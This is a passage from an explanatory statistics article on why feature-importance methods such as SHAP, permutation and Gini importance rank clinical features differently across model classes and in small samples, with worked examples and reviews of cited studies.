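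In the deterioration data, the network's top feature was the patient's level of consciousness, which was not in the top five of either other model. We can't tell from the study whether the network actually relied on it more, because only the network had a Deep Taylor ranking. Brankovic and colleagues mention both overlapping features and the different principles of the methods as possible causes, but their design doesn't separate them. Computing SHAP values for the network would have helped to do so.

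Even for a single linear model, coefficients and SHAP can rank features differently. With standardised features, a feature's mean absolute SHAP value is the size of its coefficient times its average distance from its mean. That distance is 0.80 for a normally distributed measurement but only 0.28 for a yes-or-no finding present in 2% of patients, so the rare finding's coefficient must be almost three times as large for the two to rank equally. This may partly explain why the two rankings from one logistic regression model in the thyroid nodule study correlated at 0.85 instead of 1.

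### Two versions of TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP can handle unknown features in two ways. One version fills them in from background data, as in the worked example at the start. The other needs no background data. When it reaches a cut on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by how many training patients went down it.

The second version can give different results for two trees that make identical predictions. Suppose 40 of 100 patients have both a fever and a raised white cell count, 10 have only the fever, 10 have only the raised count and 40 have neither. A model predicts a 60% risk for patients with both findings and 10% for everyone else. A tree can produce these predictions by cutting on either finding first, and both first cuts are equally good.

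For a patient with both findings, the path-weighted version works as follows on the tree that cuts on fever first.

- With nothing known, the prediction is the average, 30%.
- With only the fever known, the patient goes down the fever branch, where 40 of the 50 training patients had a raised count. The prediction is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50%.
- With only the count known, the algorithm follows both branches of the fever cut with equal weight. The prediction is 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10 = 35%.
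- With both known, the prediction is 60%.

Fever gets 22.5 percentage points and the white cell count gets 7.5. On the tree that splits on the count first, the two values swap. If all 100 patients serve as background data, each finding gets 15 points on either tree. The mean absolute SHAP over all 100 patients follows the same pattern.

| Version of TreeSHAP | First cut | Fever | White cell count |
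|---|---|---|---|
| Path weights | Fever | 16.25 | 10.25 |
| Path weights | White cell count | 10.25 | 16.25 |
| Background data | Either | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The path weights give more importance to the first feature because they use the correlation in only one direction. They set the chance of a raised count at 80% when the patient is known to have a fever, but leave the chance of a fever at 50% even when the count is known.

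*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) gives a similar example, in which two trees compute the same function but have different top features for a considerable share of the data. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) gives another, in which the same feature gets a positive value in one tree and a negative value in the other. A random forest should average out much of this effect, because SHAP values add up over trees and different trees start with different features, but boosted trees would not if most of them start with the same feature.

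Many analysts probably use path weights without choosing them. According to its documentation, SHAP, the most common software for these values, runs its tree explainer without background data by default, and another library, shapiq, defaults to the path-dependent mode. KernelSHAP always needs background data. If a study uses default TreeSHAP for its trees and KernelSHAP for its network, the two sets of results therefore differ in how they handle unknown features as well as in the model.

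### Exact and sampled values

KernelSHAP finds the credits that best reproduce the model's average predictions for different subsets of known features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, describe it as a weighted least-squares problem, in which a subset S of d features has the weight

$$w(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

With 12 features, a subset with one known feature weighs about 250 times as much as a subset with six. If the calculation includes every subset, the result is the exact Shapley value. Otherwise it is an estimate that improves as the sample of subsets grows.

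This sampling error is probably a minor cause of disagreement, and Thackshanaramana's control showed little of it. If TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP use different background data, or one of them uses path weights, their target values differ, and sampling more subsets won't remove that difference.

Sampling feature subsets is often unnecessary in small clinical studies. The 12 features in the hepatitis C data have 4,096 subsets, so with Alalawi's 30 background points, exact values would take about 123,000 predictions per person for any of the five models. More background points would also help. According to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, the squared error of the estimates is typically inversely proportional to the number of background points, so going from 30 to 300 would cut the typical error by about two-thirds.

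### Gradient-based methods for networks

A gradient measures how fast the prediction changes as one feature changes slightly. Trees have no useful gradient because their predictions are constant between split points and jump at each one, so gradient-based methods can't compare a network with a forest.

These methods also measure different things. Suppose a linear model has two features with coefficients of 2 and 1 and averages of 0 and 3. A patient has values of 0.5 and 3.

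| Method | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient times value | 1 | 3 |
| SHAP | 1 | 0 |

All three rows are correct. The gradient measures the effect of a small change, while the other two measure a contribution relative to zero or to the average patient. Standardising the features would make the last two rows identical, because every average would be zero.

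Integrated Gradients, another popular method, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference patient x′ to the actual patient x:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

Integrated Gradients can differ from SHAP even with the same reference. If a network computes the square of the first feature times the second, and both values are 1 for the patient and 0 for the reference, Integrated Gradients assigns 2/3 to the first feature and 1/3 to the second. SHAP assigns 1/2 to each, because changing either feature alone from its reference value leaves the output at 0.

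Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how much such methods disagree in practice. They applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods to the same trained models, so differences between models couldn't explain the disagreement. None of their data were medical. For a neural network trained on seven features of 4,937 criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. The plain gradient agreed well with a smoothed version of itself, and gradient times value agreed well with Integrated Gradients, but the methods in one of these pairs disagreed strongly with those in the other. The linear example shows a similar divide between sensitivity and contribution.

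Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had met such disagreements in their work. In 86% of responses to a separate survey, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. The researchers suggested that disagreement may grow with model complexity because complicated models are harder to approximate. That may be true, but the linear example shows that methods can disagree without any approximation error.

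In later work, Sarpong and Commey trace many of these disagreements to five choices that studies often leave unstated, including the reference point and the meaning of an absent feature. On this view, it makes little sense to ask which method is correct before deciding what it should measure.

### What replaces an unknown measurement?

Suppose a patient's AST is known and her ALT, a closely related liver enzyme, is not. Marginal SHAP takes ALT values from the background patients regardless of their AST, whereas conditional SHAP takes them only from patients whose AST is similar to hers. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two versions agree only when the features are independent, which clinical measurements rarely are.

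Janzing and colleagues illustrate the difference with two yes-or-no features that always have the same value. The model outputs the first and doesn't use the second. For a patient whose value is 1, marginal SHAP credits the first feature with 0.5 and the second with 0, while conditional SHAP credits each with 0.25. They argue that only the marginal version is right, because an explanation should describe what happens when someone changes an input to the model, and changing one input doesn't change the others.

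In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose. They predicted five-year mortality among 25,535 participants in a US health survey with a linear model that didn't include body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index some importance, because it correlates with waist circumference and other features in the model. This would mislead someone who wants to know how the model works. But when they simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso model, conditional SHAP found more of the 40 than marginal SHAP did. The lasso had picked a few genes from each correlated group, and conditional SHAP spread the credit to the others.

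Replacing the lasso with an elastic net, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties, also spread the credit over related measurements, even with marginal SHAP. A ranking that spreads credit this way may therefore reflect either the model or the measure.

The choice between marginal and conditional SHAP also affects how much two models appear to disagree. In the earlier example with three copies of a measurement, marginal SHAP gave the copies 9, 0 and 0 in one model and 3, 3 and 3 in the other. Conditional SHAP gives 3, 3 and 3 in both, because it depends only on predictions for combinations of values that really occur, and the models agree on those. It would therefore remove much of the disagreement that comes from duplicate measurements, but not disagreement about the shape of an effect, since the models then make different predictions for real patients.

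Conditional SHAP is hard to estimate from a few hundred patients. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, applied it to a lasso model fitted to data from 442 people with diabetes. The model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven also received credit. Exact matches between patients are so rare in such data that adding a tiny amount of noise to the measurements would give all ten features identical credit. Counting patients with similar values as matches avoided this, but the results then depended on how similar the values had to be.

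*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version that credits a feature with its total effect, including effects that pass through other features. This version requires at least partial knowledge of which features cause which. Researchers running a small study will usually have to use marginal SHAP and group the correlated features if they can't justify either these causal assumptions or a model of how the features vary together.

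### Impurity importance favours features with many values

Impurity importance has its own bias towards variables with many possible cuts. A blood test measured in 300 patients offers up to 299 cuts, while a yes-or-no finding offers one. If neither is related to the outcome, the tree compares the best of many chance results with a single one. Neighbouring cuts produce nearly the same groups, so the 299 cuts are equivalent to far fewer independent ones. But even if they were equivalent to only five, the tree would choose the blood test five times out of six.

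Strobl and colleagues (2007) concluded in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* that forest importance measures are unreliable when features differ in scale of measurement or number of categories, as they usually do in clinical datasets. In the heart failure records, for example, five of the 12 features are yes-or-no, including anaemia and smoking.

If the blood clot study used impurity importance for its random forest, this bias might explain why the central line, a yes-or-no feature, was missing from the forest's top ten. Permutation importance computed on patients the model had not seen would have been a useful check, because shuffling a feature that predicts nothing should not, on average, reduce accuracy in those patients. SHAP is less reliable for this purpose because the trees contain the chance splits and their predictions depend on them.

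There are two common remedies. One is the corrected impurity measure from *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018), which doesn't favour features with more categories and is almost as fast as the original. The other is to use conditional inference trees, which choose splits by the p-value of a statistical test instead of the drop in impurity. *On the term 'interaction' and related phrases in the literature* recommends against suggesting Gini importance to applied researchers at all.

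### Permutation and impossible patients

Permutation importance can require predictions for patients who could not exist. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that includes sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy status makes men as likely as women to be recorded as pregnant. The training data contain no pregnant men, so predictions for them depend on how the model extrapolates. Marginal SHAP has the same problem because it combines some feature values from one patient with the rest from another.

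Forests and networks extrapolate differently. Hooker and Mentch simulated 200 cases with two features correlated at 0.9, of which only the first affected the outcome. To predict the outcome for a case with a high first value and a low second one, some of the forest's trees used training cases where both values were high, and others used cases where both were low. As a result, the forest's predictions depended partly on the irrelevant feature. The predictions of neural networks fitted to the same kind of data varied much more from one network to another where there was no training data than near the data, which also raised the irrelevant feature's apparent importance.

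In a larger simulation, ten features had linear effects of different sizes on the outcome. When the features were independent, forests, networks and linear models all ranked them in the same order. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, forests and networks ranked those two above three others with the same true coefficients, while the linear models still ranked the features correctly. The problem was worse in small samples, where even weaker correlations could inflate importance.

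The disagreement disappeared with other importance measures. Some shuffled a feature only in ways consistent with the other features, and others refitted the model after removing or shuffling the feature. With 200 cases, all of them gave nearly the same order of features in forests, networks and linear models. This is good evidence that a measure can create disagreement between models that have learned much the same thing. But the simulated outcome had only straight-line effects and very little noise, so all three models could fit it well. The models would differ more on patient data.

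These alternatives measure only what a feature adds to the others, as conditional permutation does in the breast cancer data. Refitting also takes longer, though this hardly matters with a few hundred patients.

### Log-odds or probabilities

SHAP values can be in log-odds or in probabilities, and this choice alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have predicted log-odds around 0 (a risk of 50%), and feature A raises or lowers their log-odds by 1. The other half have log-odds around −4 (a risk of about 2%), and feature B raises or lowers theirs by 1.5. Each feature affects only its own half, and the background data for each patient come from the same half as the patient. Averaged over all patients, B then ranks above A in log-odds, but A ranks above B in probability.

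| Feature | Predicted risks in its half | Mean absolute SHAP, log-odds | Mean absolute SHAP, probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% or 73% | 0.50 | 0.116 |
| B | 0.4% or 7.6% | 0.75 | 0.018 |

In log-odds, B has an absolute SHAP value of 1.5 for half the patients and zero for the rest, so it averages 0.75, compared with 0.5 for A. In probabilities, A moves the risk up or down by 23 percentage points in the half of patients it affects, while B moves it by only 3.6 points in its half. B therefore ranks higher in log-odds, but A's effect is about six times as large in probabilities.

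Either scale can be appropriate, depending on how the model is used. Feature B multiplies a low-risk patient's risk by almost 19, which could matter in screening for a rare disease. Feature A matters more if a hospital acts when the risk passes 50%, since feature B never brings anyone near that level.

Software defaults can put two models on different scales. By default, SHAP's tree explainer uses the model's raw output, which is the log-odds for an XGBoost classifier but a probability for a random forest in scikit-learn. The *interpret_community.shap.tree_explainer* module, which is built on the same explainer, can use probabilities instead, but it obtains them by approximately rescaling the log-odds.

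*A machine learning approach to predict treatment response in myofascial pain patients* (Shabaan, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) used a random forest and XGBoost to predict whether injections into the jaw muscle would help patients with jaw pain. In the internal validation set of 55 patients, both models ranked mouth opening as the most important feature. The mean absolute SHAP value for mouth opening was 0.127 in the forest and 1.254 in XGBoost. These values are not comparable, as the researchers warned, so they compared the two models' feature rankings instead, which had a correlation of 0.931.

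No single factor converts log-odds to probabilities. An increase of 1.254 in log-odds raises a risk of 50% to 78%, but a risk of 5% only to 16%. Comparing ranks removes the difference in units, but the two scales still weight patients differently, as the example with A and B shows. A quality-of-life score ranked fourth in the forest and second in XGBoost. This could be a real difference between the models or a result of the scale. Computing XGBoost's SHAP values in probabilities for the same 55 patients would show which.

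How the study encoded treatment also affects the ranking. Each injected substance had its own yes-or-no column, and the columns for Botox and magnesium sulfate scored 0.085 and 0.075 in the forest. Together, the treatment columns may have mattered more than mouth opening, although none ranked above it individually.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

To compare model classes, a study needs to use the same explainer, background data, output scale and patients for every model. It should also encode the features the same way, or at least group them the same way when adding up their SHAP values. Padmanabhan and colleagues advise against comparing models with model-specific measures, such as Gini importance and regression coefficients.

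KernelSHAP can meet all these conditions for a forest, a boosted model and a network with a dozen features. The analyst can use the same 100 training patients as background data for each model, explain the predicted probability, and average over the same test patients. Probability is a more practical common scale than log-odds, which are infinite when a forest predicts a risk of exactly 0% or 100%. To check the results, the analyst can run TreeSHAP on the forest with the same background data and scale, which should give almost the same values. If it doesn't, the two explainers probably have different settings.

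A study can also test how much the choice of importance measure matters by applying two measures to each of two models. The thyroid nodule study came close to this design, and its results depended about as much on the measure as on the model class. The gap Thackshanaramana found between trees and linear models also depended heavily on the measure, but the two studies are too different to give a general figure.

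## Why does a small number of patients make the disagreement worse?

Two models can rank features differently by chance, even with the same explainer, background data and output scale. If the hospital in the placenta previa study had treated a different 403 women, the study's boosted model and neural network would both have produced somewhat different rankings. With 40,000 women the change would probably be slight, but with 403 it could easily be as large as the difference between the two models.

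### Three sources of chance

| What varies | How to isolate it | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Which patients are in the study | Resample the patients and keep the random seed | Every model |
| Random choices in training | Keep the patients and change the seed | Networks, forests, and boosting that samples rows or columns |
| Random choices in the explainer | Keep the trained model and recompute the importances | Explainers that draw background data or feature subsets at random |

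Adding trees to a forest reduces the effect of random choices in training, because the forest averages over more trees. Training a neural network for longer doesn't reliably reduce that effect.

Studies often vary several sources of randomness at once, for example when one seed sets both the train-test split and the starting weights. In *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics*, Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 60 and 115 samples of virus-infected cells. They limited the randomness by using all the training samples at every step, so the order of the samples couldn't matter. The remaining random influences on training were the starting weights and dropout, which switches off random units.

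### Where the error comes from

Learning theory divides a model's excess risk into three parts. Write R for a model's average error on new patients, f* for the best possible predictor, f_F for the best model in the class, f_n for the model in the class that best fits the n patients in the study, and f̂ for the model that training actually produces. Then

$$R(\hat f)-R(f^*)=\underbrace{R(f_F)-R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{R(f_n)-R(f_F)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{R(\hat f)-R(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

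Approximation error comes from the shapes that a model class can't fit, and more patients don't reduce it. The choice of patients contributes to estimation error, which shrinks as the study grows. Random choices in training contribute to optimisation error, although a forest fits this scheme only loosely because its randomness is deliberate. Optimisation error can be negative, since a network that stops training early may predict new patients better than one that fits the study data perfectly. The explainer's randomness isn't in the formula because it changes the feature ranking but not the predictions.

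In the earlier example of a blood marker with a threshold, fitting a straight line instead of a step raised the mean squared error from 0.183 to 0.186, an approximation error of 0.003. A linear model's estimation error is roughly the unavoidable error times the number of coefficients, divided by the number of patients. With 12 features and a constant, that is 0.183 × 13/300 = 0.008 for 300 patients and 0.0008 for 3,000. The choice of patients therefore adds more error than the wrong shape in the smaller study, but less in the larger one.

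Together the two errors come to about 0.01 with 300 patients. For squared error, excess risk equals the average squared distance between a model's predictions and the true risks, so a typical prediction is about 10 percentage points off. Two models with this excess risk are equally accurate but can be up to 20 points apart, so they can easily rank features differently. They will usually be closer, because they learn from the same patients and share some errors.

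No one can compute estimation error on real patients, because the best possible predictor is unknown. A large gap between performance on training and validation patients is a rough sign that the error is large. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Pretreatment prognostic nutritional index and immune status*, predicted the response to chemotherapy in 92 women with cervical cancer, 32 of whom did not respond. Their random forest had an average AUC of 0.902 in training and 0.739 in validation. They had decided in advance to call any gap above 0.10 unstable, so they used SHAP only to describe the model, not to draw clinical conclusions. Their caution was sensible, but the gap is an imperfect test because forests often fit their training patients almost perfectly even when they predict new patients well.

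### Retraining the model or rerunning the explainer

Hwang and colleagues compared the last two sources of chance on four public datasets. They trained five kinds of model, including a random forest, XGBoost and two neural networks, and explained individual cases using KernelSHAP with 100 background records. In one arm, they retrained each model with five seeds and kept the explainer's settings fixed. In the other, they kept the trained model and drew the background records five times. The last column of the table shows, for one of the networks, how often two runs of the explainer differed in which three features they ranked as most important.

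| Dataset | Records | Features | Larger source of disagreement | Top three changed on rerunning the explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima diabetes | 392 | 8 | Retraining, with exceptions | 30% |
| German credit | 988 | 16 | Retraining, with exceptions | 28% |
| US income | 45,960 | 8 | Explainer | 24% |
| Loan delinquency | 45,000 | 10 | Explainer | 49% |

Rerunning the explainer changed the top three slightly less often on the income data than on the diabetes data, so the reversal on the income data probably happened because retraining mattered less with more records, not because the explainer became noisier. On the loan data, however, the leading feature changed in 43% of comparisons, against 6% on the diabetes data. As Hwang and colleagues acknowledge, four datasets that differ in so many ways can't show that size is the cause.

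These figures describe explanations of single cases. Ranking features by mean absolute SHAP should reduce some of the explainer's noise. For example, if the background sample happens to have high glucose values, every patient's glucose contribution in a linear model falls by about the same amount. This raises the absolute value for some patients and lowers it for others, so the changes partly cancel in the mean.

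Researchers can eliminate the explainer's noise when a study has few patients and few features. On the diabetes data, the disagreement rounded to zero with all 313 training patients as background data, because KernelSHAP could evaluate every subset of the eight features. The credit data have too many feature subsets to evaluate them all, and the top three features still changed in roughly 9% to 13% of comparisons for the two networks.

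The problem is worse when a small study has many features. On records from 420 people tested for irregular heartbeats, with 278 features, rerunning the explainer on the same network changed the feature ranked most important in more than a third of comparisons. Retraining is therefore not always the main source of instability in small datasets.

A repeatable explainer isn't necessarily accurate. Some analysts use K-means to replace the patients in the background data with a few typical profiles, which makes repeated runs agree closely. But for a decision tree on the loan data, 89% of the top-three feature lists produced this way differed from those computed with the full background data, compared with 6% when the background was a random sample of records.

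Hwang and colleagues kept the training records fixed, so neither arm includes the variation from enrolling different patients. The total disagreement in a small clinical study is probably larger than in either arm.

### What happens as a study grows

Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) varied the number of records in *Can we Agree?*. For each of five public datasets, they chose the three best of 17 kinds of model, none of them a neural network. They trained these on 16, 32, 64 and so on up to the full dataset, using ten-fold cross-validation at each size. They measured how similar each model's SHAP values were across folds and how close each model came to a consensus, which they defined as the average importance over all the models at the largest size.

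The table shows the Spearman correlation between the number of records and each kind of similarity. A value of 1 means that similarity rose at every step, though the models may still have disagreed.

| Dataset | Records | Same model, different folds | Each model with the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS criminal records | 18,876 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Framingham heart study | 4,240 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
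| German credit | 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Pima diabetes | 768 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Student | 100 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

Poiret and colleagues call the correlations across folds significant for COMPAS, diabetes and Framingham, but after their own correction for multiple tests, only COMPAS is significant at the 5% level. The last column looks stronger, but some of the convergence is automatic because the consensus is an average of the same models trained on the full dataset. As a model's training set approaches the full dataset, the model must approach its own contribution to that average.

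The paper reports high variability below 128 records and concludes that explanations from such small samples may be spurious. The warning is reasonable, but the sample sizes doubled at each step, so the experiment couldn't locate a threshold precisely. Elsewhere, the paper gives the limit as 100.

The strength of the signal also matters. On the student data, which have only 100 records, the models were 96% to 100% accurate and their explanations agreed even at small sample sizes. On the credit data, the models predicted hardly better than chance, and their explanations first moved away from the consensus and then closer to it as records were added. Some of the agreement in the smallest samples therefore came from models that had learned almost nothing.

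### Too few patients or too few features

A low AUC can mean a study has too few patients or that it didn't measure the features that matter. Lee and colleagues showed in 2024 that these two problems can affect a feature ranking very differently. They simulated 10,000 cases with 20 independent features of steadily increasing weight and trained random forests on them. They then lowered the AUC either by repeatedly cutting the number of cases or by removing features, starting with the most important.

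Removing training cases disordered the feature ranking, slowly while the AUC stayed above about 0.8 and rapidly below that. Removing features barely changed the order of the rest, even at an AUC between 0.6 and 0.7. A forest trained on ten cases with all 20 features had an AUC of 0.68, and the importance values of neighbouring features overlapped heavily. A forest trained on all the cases with only ten features had a lower AUC, 0.62, yet its importance values clearly separated those features.

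In six medical datasets from real patients, removing features preserved the ranking better in three, and removing patients preserved it better in the other three. Only two of these differences were statistically significant. Removing features worked better in a study of 267 people with suspected heart abnormalities, and removing patients worked better in a study of 1,569 people that covered inflammatory bowel disease. Real features overlap and interact, so removing one can change how much the others matter.

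AUC alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a ranking is stable. Lee and colleagues suggest retraining on somewhat fewer patients. If performance barely changes, a low AUC is probably due to missing features rather than too few patients.

### How many patients does it take to order two features?

Lee and colleagues also estimated the chance that a sample contains enough information to put two features in the right order. In their model, each feature is a yes-or-no finding present in half the patients, independently of the others. The findings have weights that add up to 1, and a patient's score is the total weight of the findings she has. She has the outcome if her score passes a threshold.

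To compare a heavier finding with a lighter one, a study needs patients whose other findings bring them so close to the threshold that the heavier finding would push them over it and the lighter one would not. Call these patients informative. The study needs at least one informative patient with only the heavier finding, who has the outcome, and one with only the lighter finding, who doesn't. A quarter of informative patients are of each kind. Among d informative patients, the chance of having both kinds is

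$$g_d=1-2\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^d+\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^d$$

The middle term subtracts the chances of missing each kind. This counts twice the cases where both are missing, so the last term adds them back once. The result is 0.125 for two informative patients, 0.56 for five and 0.89 for ten.

Informative patients are rare when two features have similar weights. Lee and colleagues approximate the fraction of patients who are informative by the difference between the two weights. If 20 features have weights that sum to 1 and are proportional to 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, neighbouring weights differ by 1/210, so a study of 300 patients has only about 1.4 informative patients for each neighbouring pair.

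This estimate is rough because it assumes that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, when they cluster around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.13. If the threshold is also 0.5, about three times as many patients are close enough to the threshold to be informative. The table shows both estimates for 300 patients, allowing for chance variation in the number of informative patients.

| Places apart in the true order | Informative patients, even spread | Chance of enough information | Informative patients, clustered scores | Chance of enough information |
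|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 9% | 4.5 | 45% |
| 3 | 4.3 | 43% | 13 | 93% |
| 5 | 7.1 | 69% | 22 | 99% |
| 10 | 14 | 94% | 45 | Over 99% |

Even with clustered scores, data from 300 patients are more often than not insufficient to order two neighbouring features, though they can usually separate features several places apart. This fits the common pattern of models agreeing on roughly which features matter but not on their exact order.

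The chances are lower in real studies than in the table. The calculation assumes that the model already has the correct weights for the other features, that the findings completely determine the outcome, and that the findings are independent. If two findings have a correlation of 0.9, only 5% of patients have one without the other, compared with half when the findings are independent. The 45% chance for neighbours then drops to about 1%, and restoring it would take 3,000 patients.

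A small sample adds noise to each model's feature ranking. When there are too few patients to determine the order of the features, the order also depends more on how the algorithm works, such as how it divides credit between correlated measurements, and this differs between model classes.

### Rare outcomes

The number of patients with the outcome can matter more than the total number of patients. In Lee and colleagues' model, a rare outcome corresponds to a high threshold, which few patients come near. If 10% of patients have the outcome instead of 50%, the number of informative patients for two neighbouring features falls from 4.5 to about 2, and the chance of having enough information falls from 45% to 15%.

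Rai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating XAI techniques under class imbalance using CPRD data*, studied lung cancer in the UK primary care records of about 1.4 million people, of whom only 0.6% had the disease. They trained XGBoost, a random forest and a multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network) on samples of equal size in which the share with cancer ranged from 50% down to the original 0.6%. They then explained each model's predictions for the same 100 people and compared its top ten features with those of the same type of model trained on the 50% sample.

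Agreement fell as cancer became rarer. At the original proportion of cancer cases, all three classes scored below 10% on rank agreement, which is the number of features in exactly the same position divided by the number that appear in either top ten. This measure is strict enough to be zero even when both lists contain the same ten features, as happens if the first feature drops to tenth and the others each move up a place.

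Rai and colleagues attribute the change to class imbalance, but their design also changes the number of people with cancer. The training data contained 6,730 people with cancer, so a balanced sample could have at most 13,460 people. A sample of that size with the original proportion has only about 81 people with cancer. A useful control would have been a balanced sample of 162 people, 81 of them with cancer. If the rankings from that sample were just as different, the small number of cases would be enough to explain the change.

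The study also doesn't compare two balanced models trained on different people. Its significance tests compare each model with the balanced reference, which agrees perfectly with itself, so any noticeable change in ranking counts as significant. Two balanced networks with different starting weights might also have differed significantly on the same test.

Still, the fitted curves illustrate how the models diverge when there are few cases to constrain them. With balanced data, all three models predicted a higher risk of lung cancer at older ages. At the original proportion of cases, XGBoost's curve for age became erratic, the forest's curve still mostly rose, and the network's curve remained nearly straight. For smoking, the forest predicted a higher risk for current smokers than for former smokers, but the network predicted the highest risk for former heavy smokers.

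### Why cross-validation folds look stable

Some clinical researchers check their feature rankings by comparing them across cross-validation folds. Five-fold cross-validation leaves out a different fifth of the patients each time, so any two training sets share three-quarters of their patients. Because of this overlap, the rankings tend to be similar across folds even if a new group of patients would give a different ranking.

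Because the training sets in five-fold cross-validation share patients, a quantity that behaves like an average over patients typically differs between two of them by only an estimated 56% as much as it would between two separate studies of full size. With ten folds the figure is 35%, so a researcher can make a ranking look more stable by using more folds.

In *An Interpretable Fuzzy Distance-Based Ensemble Framework with SHAP Analysis*, Syed, Taha and colleagues (2026) ran such a check on a combination of four boosted models. On the Pima diabetes data, the order of the top five features had an average Kendall correlation of 0.88 between folds. Kendall correlation is based on how many pairs of features are in the same order in both rankings. Swapping two neighbours in a list of five lowers it from 1 to 0.8, so an average of 0.88 corresponds to slightly more than one swap for every two comparisons.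 Syed and colleagues concluded that the risk factors were robust to variations in the training data.

This is believable for glucose and body mass index, which took the top two places in every fold. Their mean absolute SHAP values, 0.38 and 0.24, were well above the 0.15 of insulin in third place. The check is less informative about the lower places. In a second diabetes dataset of 2,000 people, where the correlation between folds was 0.92, family history was third instead of insulin. The two populations differ, so the change isn't purely chance, but it shows that stability across folds is weak evidence that a ranking will hold for other patients.

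A second study shows that a ranking can look stable even when the model hardly predicts the outcome. In *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 88 patients after hip fracture surgery. They repeated five-fold cross-validation ten times and counted how often each feature was among the top five in the 50 resulting models. For pain relief, their three models had AUCs between 0.515 and 0.566, barely better than guessing. Yet the same four features, including bone density and platelet count, consistently led the rankings, and the researchers call them robust correlates of pain reduction.

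All fifty models come from the same 88 people, so they provide less evidence than fifty models trained on separate groups of patients would. Two training sets from different repetitions share about 80% of their patients on average. A chance pattern among those 88 people will therefore appear in most of the models. The paper notes that an unexpected association between worse bone density and more pain relief could reflect the small sample.

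In the same audit's models of daily functioning, platelet count was among the top five features in 90% of folds for XGBoost but only 32% for the random forest. One unusual fold can't explain that gap, but the cause is less clear. Chen, Huang and colleagues suggest that forests concentrate importance on one of several correlated features while boosting redistributes it, but experiments with near-duplicate measurements have found the reverse. The forest may also have had less freedom to fit chance patterns in platelet counts, because its trees had to have at least five patients in each final group, while XGBoost ran with its default settings.

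### A baseline from refitting

To tell whether two model classes really rank features differently, an analyst first needs to measure how much each class's rankings vary from one fit to the next. The analyst can draw many bootstrap samples, each the size of the study and drawn with replacement from its patients, and refit both models to every sample with a new seed. For quantities that behave like averages, two bootstrap samples differ by about as much as two separate studies would, so they avoid the main weakness of cross-validation folds. They can't correct for a study whose patients are unrepresentative.

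If the analyst compares two forests trained on different samples, the comparison between a forest and a network also has to use different samples. Otherwise, the shared patients raise the agreement between the forest and the network and can hide a real difference between the model classes.

Suppose that rankings from two refitted forests correlate at 0.75 on average and those from two refitted networks at 0.55. If both classes had the same typical ranking, the correction for noise used earlier implies that a forest and a network would correlate at about

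$$\sqrt{0.75\times 0.55}\approx 0.64$$

An observed correlation of 0.63 would then be no evidence of a difference between the classes, even though it is well below the forests' 0.75. A correlation of 0.40 would suggest that the classes do rank the features differently. Much of the baseline depends on the less stable class, so the baseline is most important in comparisons with networks, which often disagree with one another.

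Disagreement between model classes is therefore evidence of a difference between them only when it exceeds the disagreement between refits of the same class. In the placenta previa study, D-dimer ranked first in the boosted model and fourth in the network, but each model was fitted only once. If refitting the boosted model moved D-dimer anywhere between first and fourth, the two rankings would give no reason to think that boosting and networks treat it differently. The difference would need an explanation other than chance if D-dimer stayed first in nearly every boosted model and fourth in nearly every network.

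## When models disagree, is any of the rankings right?

If refitting confirms that boosting and neural networks rank D-dimer differently, which ranking a clinician should believe depends on what they want to know. People use the same importance chart to find out which features a model uses, which carry information about the outcome in the population, and which cause the outcome. These three questions can have different answers even with unlimited data.

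In a hypothetical example, an infection makes half the patients severely ill. Doctors give a drug to all the severely ill patients and to no one else. The drug lowers their risk of death from 50% to 40%, while mildly ill patients have a risk of 10%. One model predicts a risk of 40% for patients who received the drug and 10% for everyone else. Another predicts 40% for severely ill patients and 10% for everyone else. The two models make the same prediction for every patient.

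| | Drug | Severe illness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP, model that uses the drug | 15 points | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, model that uses severity | 0 | 15 points |
| Death rate of patients with it, compared with the rest | 30 points higher | 30 points higher |
| Effect on the risk of death | 10 points lower (if severely ill) | 40 points higher (if untreated) |

Each model's ranking is right about that model. As claims about the population, the two rankings contradict each other, and both are wrong because the drug and severity predict death equally well. Neither ranking shows that the drug saves lives. The drug even has positive SHAP values in the model that uses it, as if it raised the risk.

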